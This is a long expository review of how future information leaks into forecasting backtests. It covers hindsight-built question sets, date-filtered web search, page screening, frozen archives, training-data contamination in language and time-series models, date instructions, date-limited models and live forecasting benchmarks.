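Some researchers get more questions by writing them afterwards from news articles, so an article from November 2024 becomes a question that someone could supposedly have asked in October. But newspapers report what happened much more often than what failed to happen, and details of the event end up in the question. One set includes a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific in this way, though they call the judgement subjective. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly by using such shortcuts.

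Researchers have tried adding copies of the questions, altered so that the correct answer is the opposite. This balances the answers, but the copies have the same odd level of detail as the originals. Another remedy is to edit the wording. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) uses a language model to compare each question with its answer and rewrite any part that gives the answer away. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that more than 40% of the questions in that project contained the answer before editing. Editing cannot change which events became questions, so a company that closed with little press coverage will still be missing.

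Wang and colleagues also criticise a question set called Hindcast, which takes its questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Hindcast keeps only markets where earlier posts on the discussion site Reddit strongly supported the side that later won. Even if every post predates the outcome, the outcome still determined which questions were kept. A forecaster who always follows the Reddit majority would therefore do far better on this set than on questions that are still open.

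Their own set, FABench, draws on events that were pending at the origin, 1 July 2026. Many come from calendars of scheduled releases, and a fixed rule computes the threshold from earlier figures, so the threshold cannot depend on the answer. One question is whether the first estimate of UK growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the first quarter.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote some of FABench's 287 questions with the outcomes visible. A forecaster who knew when they assembled the set could also have answered at least one question without any research. Their example of a Polymarket question asks whether GPT-6 would be released by 30 September 2026. All the Polymarket questions in the set had resolved by 16 September, and a question like this can resolve before its deadline only to "yes".

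### Searching the past with a present-day engine

Most forecasting systems search the web, and testers commonly use the search engine's date filter to exclude pages published after the forecast origin. The truncation check does not work here, because the tester cannot delete every later page from the live web and search again.

Date filters fail because a page's listed date often differs from when its text was written. Publishers update articles without changing the date, search engines estimate dates incorrectly, and pages show new headlines beside old articles. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, with results restricted to January to September of that year. One result was dated 14 January 2024 but mentioned the prize.

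The order of search results can leak later information even if every page is old. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about US politics near the top, although the date had no special link to politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology. Paleka and colleagues present these results as strong hints that the engine uses later information to rank old pages, because nobody can see how Google would have ranked the same pages in 2018.

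El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured this leakage on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. For each question they wrote 10 to 20 search queries, limited the results to dates before the question opened, and collected about 100 pages. A language model then graded each page's information from after that date on a scale from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (gives the answer). They repeated the audit on DuckDuckGo with 389 of the questions.

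| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one strongly leaking page (grade 3 or 4) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer (grade 4) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Leaks were more common for older origins. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information when the origin was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. Some leaks came from pages that their owners kept updating, such as a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023, and others came from boxes of related articles. One page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking its date would not have caught the leak. A page can also leak an answer by not listing an event. For example, a timeline of US-Iran conflict that runs to 2025 and includes no war reveals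 that there was none by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much this matters by having the model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions using different groups of pages from the Google audit.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak to full leaks (grades 2 to 4) | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Strong or full leaks (grades 3 and 4) | 4.8 | 0.108 |
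| Full leaks only (grade 4) | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The model's Brier score was 0.108 with strongly leaking pages, but with leak-free pages it was barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time.

The 0.134 fall in Brier score overstates the effect of leakage on a typical backtest. El Lahib and colleagues chose the 93 questions because each had at least one page that gave the answer, and they supplied the leaking pages without the clean ones that normally appear alongside them. If the score fell by 0.134 on the 41% of questions with such a page and stayed the same on the others, the average would fall by about 0.055. A forecaster that reads few pages would also see fewer leaks. If 5 of 100 pages leak strongly, a forecaster that reads ten at random has a 42% chance of seeing at least one of the five.

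The counts per question are also sensitive to the grader's mistakes. If it wrongly gave the top grade to one clean page in 200, 39% of questions with 99 clean pages would appear to have a full leak. Two people checked 134 of its grades, and it matched them exactly 76% of the time. That sample contained plenty of examples of every grade, so it gives little information about rare false alarms among thousands of clean pages. The large improvement in the forecasts is better evidence that many of the leaks were real, though the grader knew each answer and may have flagged old pages whose predictions happened to be right.

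### Screening each page

A common safeguard is to have a second language model read every search result and drop those with information from after the forecast date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines this screen with a date-filtered search, date limits on its other data tools and a block on web addresses that might show the answer. A different model then checked 2,272 search results. The screen had removed 320 of the 341 results that the checker flagged as leaks, along with 577 that it did not flag. The 21 remaining leaks were about 1.5% of the results the forecaster saw, but they affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search.

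No person verified these verdicts, and both models made mistakes. The screen rejected a page on typical June weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025. The checker flagged an old report on Ethiopia because of the title of a link.

Screening can also bias a backtest even when it removes every leak. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have been wrong before its publisher updated it. A forecaster at the time would have read the wrong version and perhaps been misled. The screen removes the updated page, so the model avoids that mistake and the backtest overestimates the model's ability.

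The screening model should not be given the answer. According to Wang and colleagues, the filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) is given it, and once withheld a legitimate prediction of an award nomination, published two days before the announcement, because it matched the outcome. Wang and colleagues' own screen receives neither the question nor the answer. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages because it judged that they contained later information, and it also withholds any page whose timing stays unclear. When they screened 3,087 pages again with the same model set to reason harder, 95.7% of the decisions were the same, and the second run found later information in only 14 pages that had passed. The screen is consistent, but both runs could make the same mistakes.

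### Frozen archives and older ranking methods

A frozen archive avoids most of this trouble by storing pages before the outcome exists. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million news articles from 141 sites. Its creators rejected live search services such as Brave because they found faults in the date filters. By contrast, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses Brave because its date filter seemed more dependable than the alternatives.

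An archive can leak later information if it dates articles too early. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the publication or modification date that the site supplies, and the time of capture only if the site supplies neither. Suppose a site publishes an article on 3 May and corrects it on 10 May without changing the date, and the archive captures it on 12 May. The corrected text would then count as available on 3 May. Wang and colleagues use the capture date, which prevents this but makes some articles available a few days late.

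Search rankings can also leak later information. The search system of an earlier benchmark, BTF-2, returns only stored pages but orders them by a live Google search, so later events can still push a page to the top. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an embedding model older than the forecast origin, which matches texts by meaning. *AlphaBet* uses one from 2025, which is safe for questions asked in 2026 but may not be for the earliest articles in its archive, from March 2025.

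The other option is a method that learns nothing about events, such as TF-IDF or its successor BM25. These score a page by how often it contains the query's words and give rare words more weight. A word's rarity depends on the collection, so adding later articles can change the ranking of earlier ones. In simple TF-IDF the weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of articles and n the number that contain the word. If 200 of a million articles up to 2018 mention Wuhan, the word's weight is 8.5. If the archive runs to 2020 and 30,000 of its 1.5 million articles mention the city, the weight is 3.9, and the same search of the same old articles can return them in a different order. Wang and colleagues therefore compute all word counts from articles captured before the origin. With an archive like this, the tester can apply the truncation check to search by deleting the later articles and checking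 that the results stay the same.

Frozen archives reduce coverage, and word matching misses articles that use different words for the same thing. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* argues that a small archive does not resemble the web that agents will search once deployed. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, is larger, but *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that it holds only some versions of each site and limits how fast a program can request them.

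Wang and colleagues tested eight models on the same questions without search, with an archive of 20 million news articles and 684 Wikipedia pages, with screened web search, and with both the archive and the web search. The table gives the results for four of the models, converted to Brier scores.

| Model | No search | Archive only | Screened web only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.180 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
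| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.190 | 0.178 | 0.183 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.241 | 0.233 |

Averaged over all eight models, the archive alone gave about four-fifths of the gain from using both sources. Search can therefore improve forecasts a good deal without leakage, so a large gain from search in another backtest is not proof of a leak.

Screened web search was slightly better than the archive for every model, by 0.003 to 0.012. Wang and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that little later information got through. That is plausible, but the gap does not cap the effect of leakage, since a leak could have made up for useful pages that the screen withheld. The gap could also arise without leakage, because adding the web helped most on technology, health and culture, where the decisive evidence is often on a company's or regulator's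 site that a news archive does not cover. On finance and the economy, the archive alone did about as well.

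## Models whose training data run past the forecast date

A frozen archive limits what a model can read during a backtest, but it cannot remove what the model learnt beforehand. Developers pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. If many articles in the collection report that a party won an election, the model becomes more likely to name that party as the winner, even when asked to forecast the result as if the vote had not yet happened.

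Training data can reveal the answer to a forecasting question even if the question itself never appears there. Zhang and Stadie point out in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that later events both decide the answer and shape what people write afterwards. For example, if the question is whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023, training data that runs to mid-2024 may include the official announcement, or only reports of factories closing. Either can move the model's forecast towards the outcome.

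### Why a stated training cutoff is approximate

Paleka and colleagues warn that developers publish a training cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to guarantee a test free of leakage. The date may cover only pretraining, and developers often tune the model afterwards on newer data, such as users' ratings of its answers. Some developers, including Mistral, publish no cutoff. A chat service's built-in instructions can also add later facts. Claude.ai's instructions reportedly stated that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

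The August 2024 version of GPT-4o gives its cutoff as October 2023 and normally reports no record of a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date and place, 15 November in San Francisco. This is weak evidence of a later cutoff, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October and the model could have guessed the date.

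If a model's weights do not change after release, they cannot contain information from after the release date. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a margin of a few months after the stated cutoff, which now ends close to the release date because developers release models sooner after the cutoff. Anyone who can see a model's word probabilities can also check the cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026), which trains models on text up to a given year, measures perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text word by word. For a model with a 2020 cutoff, perplexity rises steadily on text written after 2020.

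### A check that flags clean models

Testers often compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and suspect leakage if the earlier scores are better. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison on questions where leakage was impossible. They collected 1,646 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark, that resolved between July 2024 and July 2026. For each of five leading models, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff. They split each model's questions into earlier and later groups at the median resolution date, and measured how much each forecast's Brier score beat the human crowd's.

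GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all did significantly better on their older questions, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor would have flagged all four for leakage, even though they could not have seen the outcomes. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017, and it had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period.

Recency explains the gaps. A model with a December 2025 cutoff has much fresher background knowledge for a question that resolves in February 2026 than for one that resolves in July. When Zhang and Stadie restricted all five models to MiniMax-M3's period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017. The confidence intervals still reached about 0.05 in either direction, so small differences may remain. But a model with undeclared later training data would probably have kept a larger gap than the others, and none did.

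Adding more questions to the backtest would not show how much leakage improved the model's score. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.12 on questions that resolved before its training cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Without leakage, it might still have scored 0.12 on the earlier questions, or it might have scored 0.20, in which case leakage hid 0.08 of error. Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores are compatible with any amount of leakage from 0 to 0.88, the distance from 0.12 to the worst possible score of 1. The upper end is absurd, but ruling it out requires information from outside the backtest. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage either, because the earlier questions may have been harder and leakage may have offset the difference.

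### What partial recall is worth

To work out where leakage matters most, Zhang and Stadie assume that recalled information pulls the honest forecast part of the way towards the truth:

P = (1 − w) × P_honest + w × Y

Y is the outcome, 0 or 1, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 for no leakage to 1 for full recall. The pull shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w, so it shrinks the squared error by (1 − w)². The Brier score therefore falls by

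(P_honest − Y)² × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without leakage, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If the model's memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score is 0.09, which is 75% lower. Moving the forecast 30% of the way, to 0.58, lowers the score by 51%.

How much recall lowers the Brier score also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the honest forecast had been 0.9, the score would have been 0.01, so even perfect recall could lower it by only 0.01. Half-recalling the surprising event lowers the total score as much as fully recalling 27 such predictable ones. The number of outcomes a model has memorised is therefore a poor measure of how much leakage improves its score. The formula leaves out recalled information that misleads the model, such as a false early report.

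### Two outside references

One way to estimate leakage is to compare a model's forecast errors just before and just after its training cutoff. Its legitimate knowledge should become stale gradually, but its memory of outcomes stops at the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there is evidence of leakage. This estimate applies only near the cutoff. It can also be too small, because little text about the last outcomes before the cutoff may have reached the training data, and some outcomes just after it were practically settled beforehand, such as an election with decisive polls.

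The other reference is a clean model that cannot have seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the suspect model's Brier score rises from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.20 afterwards, while the clean model's rises from 0.17 to 0.22 on the same questions. The clean model's rise of 0.05 comes from recency and any change in difficulty. The remaining 0.03 of the suspect model's rise is leakage, which gives it a corrected score of 0.15 on the earlier questions. The clean model can be weaker overall, but its accuracy has to change with time in the same way. If it is too weak to benefit from recent knowledge, the method counts the suspect model's benefit from recency as leakage.

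Zhang and Stadie tested both estimators by deliberately leaking answers to a model. They made two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, and trained each further on the same 95 million tokens (words or word pieces) of ordinary text, mixed with invented news documents about questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff in April 2026. One copy's documents stated the outcomes. The other's were the same but with the outcomes removed, so that copy gained recent knowledge but no answers. They randomly varied the number of documents per question from 0 to 64 across 988 questions.

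With no documents, the difference between the copies was close to zero (−0.003). One document lowered the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 documents by about 0.04 and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the reduction was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly well but overestimated the reduction on the hardest questions, where the model absorbed less of the leaked information.

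The jump at the pretend cutoff was 0.052 for the leaky copy and 0.012 for the clean one. The jump correctly located the leak, but the leaked outcomes had improved the average forecast by only 0.024. Much of the difference came from a side effect. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the leaky copy became more likely to answer "no" to any question. This hurt its forecasts little on the earlier questions, where "yes" was rare, and more on the later ones, where 36% of the answers were "yes". A jump therefore measures the total effect of the contamination at the cutoff, and the average inflation of the score may be smaller. The experiment also used a single base model and added the leak at the end of its training, so the effects may differ in size for leaks from ordinary pretraining.

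### What the estimators found in leading models

Zhang and Stadie then compared five models with GPT-5, whose September 2024 cutoff came before all the questions in the test. They chose GPT-5 in advance because its forecasts most resembled those of their main target, Qwen3.5-35B. The table gives the improvement in Brier score on questions from before July 2025 compared with later ones.

| Model | Simple gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's |
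|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.060 | +0.020 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 |

None of the adjusted gaps shows significant leakage, but the test could reliably detect only leaks of at least about 0.05 to 0.10. It also compares two periods that may both lie within Qwen's training data, since the developer gives its cutoff only as 2026. The test would miss a leak of equal size on both sides of July 2025. Replacing GPT-5 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo raised Qwen's adjusted gap to 0.055, which shows how a weak comparison model can mislead.

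A search for jumps at the documented cutoffs of four models, including GPT-5.5, also found no significant ones. A sharper comparison did find one for GPT-5.5. It used forecasts that GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 had made live and that ForecastBench had archived before the outcomes existed. GPT-5.5's advantage over these forecasts fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124). The earlier search may have missed this jump because its comparison models had January 2026 cutoffs and could have memorised the same outcomes. The evidence for a leak is fairly strong, but it relies on only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same kind of comparison produced jumps of up to 0.048 at dates where there should be none.

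The method also worked on programming problems with known contamination. The solve rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each fell 9 to 10 percentage points relative to newer models at their own cutoffs, and did not jump significantly at the other dates tested. With four later models, the method found no clear leak. For GPT-5 it gave a large negative result, probably because the comparison models improved more on recent problems than GPT-5, which violates the assumption behind the method.

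### Time-series models that trained on the benchmark

Pretrained time-series models, such as Chronos, TimesFM and Moirai, learn from a large collection of series and then forecast new ones without further training. Developers often draw this collection from the same public archives as the benchmarks, so the training data may include a benchmark series or a closely related one, such as readings of the same storms from a nearby weather station.

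Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, looked for this effect in rainfall records from 2010 to 2014. They matched 299 stretches of 576 days, day by day, to the files released as Chronos's training data. For comparison, they took 300 stretches from the same years at gauges missing from those files, typically 39 km from a gauge that was included. The models forecast the last 64 days of each stretch from the first 512.

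All four sizes of Chronos forecast rain slightly worse at gauges in their training data than at other gauges. So did five models from other families whose published training lists do not include these gauges, which suggests that the gauges themselves are harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimate that training on a gauge's record reduced Chronos's loss, the quantity it minimises in training, by at most 5 to 6%. This limit is below the 11.5% effect that the study could reliably detect because the measured difference was in the opposite direction.

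They avoided comparing old rain with rain recorded after the models' release. Rain since June 2024 was easier to forecast than earlier rain, and that gap was about twice the gap between the two groups of gauges. A before-and-after check would therefore have tended to hide a leak here, whereas with language models, recency made clean models look leaky.

Yang and colleagues also planted series in a small training set and trained six models on it. Exact copies gave most models a detectable advantage after 8 to 80 exposures, but Moirai had none after 320. They estimate that Chronos was pretrained on each day of a rainfall record about once, and on an exact 576-day stretch almost never, which would explain why they found no advantage. Only TimesFM clearly benefited from both near-copies and blends of a series with others. An advantage would probably take more exposures to appear in ordinary pretraining,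 because the planted copies made up 19% of the small training set and no further training followed them.

Other experiments found larger effects. Yang and colleagues cite one in which Moirai, retrained without its benchmark's training data, scored worse than the original model on most of the affected datasets, especially at long horizons. In another, training a small model on related series from the same period changed its error by about 12% on average. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* notes that significant effects have appeared only in isolated cases, and recommends test periods that begin after all the pretraining data end.

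### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The easiest safeguard to apply to a language model is an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 2023". *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested such instructions on three kinds of question and counted them as successful when the model changed its answer in the right direction.

| Kind of question | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
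| Direct facts | Who is US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean, as of 2010? | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

As of 2018, the right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, because nobody could have foreseen the pandemic that delayed the games. Most forecasting questions resemble this one, since a model can use what it knows about later events without mentioning them. Models trained to reason at length succeeded on 48 to 72% of such questions, compared with 13 to 20% for ordinary models. A changed answer can still be wrong, so *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) adds a stricter measure that counts only answers that were correct as of the earlier date.

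Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested the instruction on forecasting itself. They gave nine models 477 questions, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. Without the instruction, the models scored about 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243). Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap on average, leaving a gap of about 0.07. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

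The two sets come from different periods, so recency may explain some of the remaining gap. To check this, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. GPT-5.1, with a September 2024 cutoff, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of the year, scored 0.136. The models did about equally well on questions neither could have seen. DeepSeek's advantage could still combine remembered outcomes with fresher background, but both count as leakage in a backtest that starts in January 2023.

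Asking the models to reason step by step did not close the gap, even though about 98% of their written explanations contained no reference to later events. Models trained to reason referred to later events less often in their explanations than the others did, but had larger gaps (0.097 against 0.067). This seems to contradict their better results on the Olympics type of question. One possible reason is that those questions have a definite answer as of the earlier date, which a model can work out, whereas a forecast has no such answer and memory can shift a probability unnoticed.

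### Checking an explanation claim by claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, by Zhang, Chen and Stadie, also inspects explanations, but weights each claim by its effect on the forecast. A program splits the explanation into individual claims and searches for the earliest date anyone could have known each one. It then estimates each claim's effect by rerunning the forecast with different subsets of the claims.

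Suppose an explanation contains claims A and B, and the model's prediction score is 50 with neither, 60 with A alone, 80 with B alone and 85 with both. Adding A raises the score by 10 if it comes first and by 5 if it comes second, an average of 7.5. The average for B is 27.5. These averages are called Shapley values. If only B postdates the forecast origin, the leakage rate is B's share of the total 35-point gain, 27.5 / 35 or 79%, although only half the claims leak.

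The study covers 2,769 yes-or-no questions, of which 1,942 resolved before all three models' cutoffs and 827 after them. It compares a plain instruction about the date, the same instruction with self-review, date-filtered search, and a system called TimeSPEC. TimeSPEC searches, checks each claim, tries to replace any that postdate the forecast date, and writes its forecast from the approved claims. The table gives the leakage rate and, in brackets, the Brier score for the 1,942 earlier questions.

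| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date instruction | 5.2% (0.195) | 2.7% (0.132) | 1.0% (0.161) |
| Instruction and self-review | 1.6% (0.201) | 1.7% (0.132) | 0.8% (0.160) |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% (0.146) | 8.9% (0.122) | 4.7% (0.158) |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% (0.161) | 1.0% (0.126) | 0.8% (0.161) |

On the 827 later questions, the leakage rate with a plain instruction was 0.2 to 0.6%, so the method raises few false alarms. With date-filtered search, the rate was still 17 to 19%, and all of that leakage came from the retrieved pages.

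The method can examine only what the model writes, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that a model can use an outcome that its explanation never mentions. TimeSPEC's last step also uses the same model, with the same memory, so TimeSPEC's low leakage rates do not establish that its Brier scores are unaffected by leakage.

Three smaller tests with Qwen3.5-35B indicate how much performance depends on leaked information. In one, the model ranked shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020, as if the pandemic were still unknown. It scored 0.704 with the date instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC, where random ranking would score 0.5. Even the lower score may include some memory of the crash. On 100 US Supreme Court cases, the two methods scored about the same, probably because briefs and precedents from before the ruling contain most of the useful evidence. On 137 basketball contracts,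 TimeSPEC was more accurate than the date instruction (0.695 against 0.635) because it found comparable earlier contracts. Plain date-filtered search scored 0.889 on the same contracts, but with a leakage rate of 62%. Removing leaks can therefore greatly reduce a score inflated by search without making the forecast worse than one from the model's unaided memory.

### Hidden names and later questions

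Testers can also hide names and dates, so that "Boeing, March 2020" becomes "Company A, month 3". Zhang and Stadie mention work in finance that uses this method to separate look-ahead bias from a model's ability to interpret news. The model cannot use the name to recall the outcome, but other details may still identify the case, as a basketball player's age, position and statistics could. Hiding names also removes legitimate knowledge, such as a company's debts or past product failures, so a lower score does not show how much of the original score came from leakage.

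Using only questions that resolve after the training cutoff, plus a margin, keeps their outcomes out of the model's training data. The forecast date must also come after the cutoff. Otherwise, a model with a December 2025 cutoff may have been trained on two months of news that no forecaster had when a question opened in October 2025.

Testing only on questions resolved after a model's training cutoff doesn't weaken the model, but it leaves few questions, and fewest for the newest models. To compare several models, the tester has to start the test period after the latest cutoff among them. Li and colleagues could count only questions resolved after January 2025 as clean, although one of their models had a cutoff of April 2024. The tester should also use the same questions for every model, because the length of the test period affects how much a more recent cutoff helps.

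### Models trained only on text up to a date

The most thorough way to prevent leakage is to train a separate model for each period on text from before it. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) explains that finance in particular needs such models because asset price records are too limited for researchers to test only on the latest years, so most studies rely on backtests. *NoLBERT* (2025) also excludes older text, training only on text from 1976 to 1995, to avoid outdated word meanings as well as future events. "Running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s, and a model trained on a whole century of text may confuse that with running software.

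These models are less capable because they are small and train on less text. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained PIT-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a version at the end of each year of text from 2013 to 2024. The table gives average accuracy on seven tests of common sense and language understanding.

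| Model | Parameters | Date-limited | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT | 1.5 billion | Yes | 48.9% |
| PIT-1.5B | 1.5 billion | Yes | 53.8% |
| PIT-4B | 4 billion | Yes | 58.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 1 billion | No | 58.5% |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | No | 66.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 billion | No | 69.2% |

PIT-4B trails an ordinary model of the same size by 11 points and only matches one a quarter as large, so Kelly and colleagues are generous in concluding that avoiding look-ahead bias reduces performance very little. The gap is about 1 point on questions about everyday physical tasks and 27 points on easy science questions. The table also covers only the versions from the end of 2024. A backtest that starts in 2014 needs the 2013 version of PIT-4B, which was trained on the least text and is probably weaker.

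Kelly and colleagues also tuned the model to follow instructions, using example conversations published around 2024. They removed examples that mention later events, but any they missed could leak later information into the early tuned versions.

The loss in performance was smaller in a financial test. Kelly and colleagues predicted share returns from news articles dated 2014 to May 2020, processing each year's articles with the version of PIT-4B from the previous December. Portfolios based on PIT-4B had annual Sharpe ratios of about 1.0 to 1.5, compared with roughly 0.7 for ChronoGPT. Using the final version for every year gave similar results, although its training data ran years past the articles. The researchers suggest that learning to predict the next word of later text does not necessarily help a model predict returns.

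*DatedGPT* tested news headlines and reached a different conclusion. It compared the latest version of each family of models with versions trained only on text up to the year before each headline, and found that look-ahead inflated how well the models predicted returns. ChronoGPT was an exception, perhaps because it predicted returns poorly anyway. *DatedGPT* trains each yearly version of its own model from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, so later versions do not benefit from more training text. How much a language model's memory distorts a trading backtest therefore seems to depend on the model and on how the researcher turns text into a trading signal.

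A weak date-limited model can still be useful. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents versions of ChronoGPT, starting with one limited to text up to 1999, as a conservative lower bound. If such a model predicts returns from headlines, its success cannot come from outcomes in its training data. The paper also suggests comparing it with an ordinary model of similar size to gauge look-ahead bias, but the gap between the two would also reflect any difference in ability. A date-limited model cannot replace a leading one in an audit, either. Its cutoff would have to come before every question in the test, and Zhang and Stadie argue that this would make it too outdated for the comparison.

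## Backtests compared with live forecasts

Training a language model only on old text keeps later events out of its training data, but the people who build and test it still know about those events. Recording forecasts before the outcomes exist keeps that knowledge out of the test too. Researchers in finance, epidemiology, weather forecasting and language modelling have compared backtests with live forecasts, or close equivalents, and the gap between their results varies widely.

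### What a live forecast rules out and what it costs

On 31 January 2026, nobody knows how many bicycles the shop will sell in February. No training row, centred average or later correction can contain that number, no language model can have been trained on it, and the owner can't choose a model for how well it fits February's sales. A live forecast therefore prevents leaks by all five routes, including leaks the owner has not thought of. The owner only has to record the forecast before anyone knows the outcome and not change it afterwards.

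Even when a backtest uses data from after a model's release, the researchers' own choices can leak outcomes into it. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) forecasts the carbon intensity of electricity up to 96 hours ahead in nine Nordic market zones. Its test hours all come after the public release of two pretrained models, Timestral and Chronos-2, so neither model could have trained on the outcomes. The researchers still do not count the test as live, because they ran the forecasts after those hours had passed and could have looked at the outcomes before settling the rest of the procedure. They reduced this risk by preregistering the comparison, which means fixing the plan in advance. They also keep a log of forecasts that a scheduled program issues a few hours after each midnight origin. Most of the 96 hours are still to come at that point, but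 a few have passed, so the program uses no data from after midnight.

Live benchmarks routinely record forecasts before the outcomes are known. *EnergyBench* (2026) locks its forecasts for European power markets before each day's deadline and stores a copy of every input, so anyone can recompute the scores. ForecastBench, Prophet Arena and FutureX test language models on events that have not happened yet.

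The main drawback of live forecasting is the long wait for enough outcomes. The first results from *EnergyBench* cover 32 days. Ashley calculated that even with 40 independent test points, and a correlation of 0.5 between two models' errors, one model's mean squared error must be about 1.6 times the other's to confirm a lead. The benchmark scores many forecasts each day, but markets share weather and fuel prices, so these provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

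Wang and colleagues also point out that a live benchmark can only use events that happen to be pending, and that scores from different periods are not comparable because the questions differ. A model that scores 0.18 in June may be no better than one that scores 0.20 in September. Live forecasting also doesn't prevent selective reporting. If a team records forecasts from 50 models and publishes only the best record, luck will make that model look better than it is, as happens when a team picks the best of many backtests.

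### Trading rules after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, studied 97 published predictors of share returns, such as a company's size or its recent returns. For each predictor, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares that should do best according to the original study and betting against the fifth that should do worst, and they compared this return across three periods.

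| Period | Average length | Average monthly return |
|---|---|---|
| The original study's sample | 323 months | 0.582% |
| After the sample, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% |
| After publication, up to 2013 | 156 months | 0.264% |

In a regression that compares each predictor with its own past, returns were 26% lower after the sample ended and 58% lower after publication than they were within the sample. Few traders knew the rules before publication, so the 26% mostly reflects selection. Researchers publish predictors that did well in their sample, and some of that success was luck. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as an upper bound on this effect, because some traders read working papers and began to use the rules early. At least 32 percentage points of the fall therefore come from traders who learnt the rules from the published studies and competed the profits away.

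Other evidence supports the explanation that traders exploited the published predictors. After publication, trading volume rose in the shares each predictor covered, and short selling shifted towards those with low predicted returns. Each predictor's portfolio also began to move more closely with portfolios based on other published predictors, and less closely with those based on unpublished ones. Returns held up better where the shares were hard to trade or risky to bet on, which would have discouraged traders from using the predictor. Returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, but this fits both trading and luck as explanations, since large profits attract competitors and lucky results fade.

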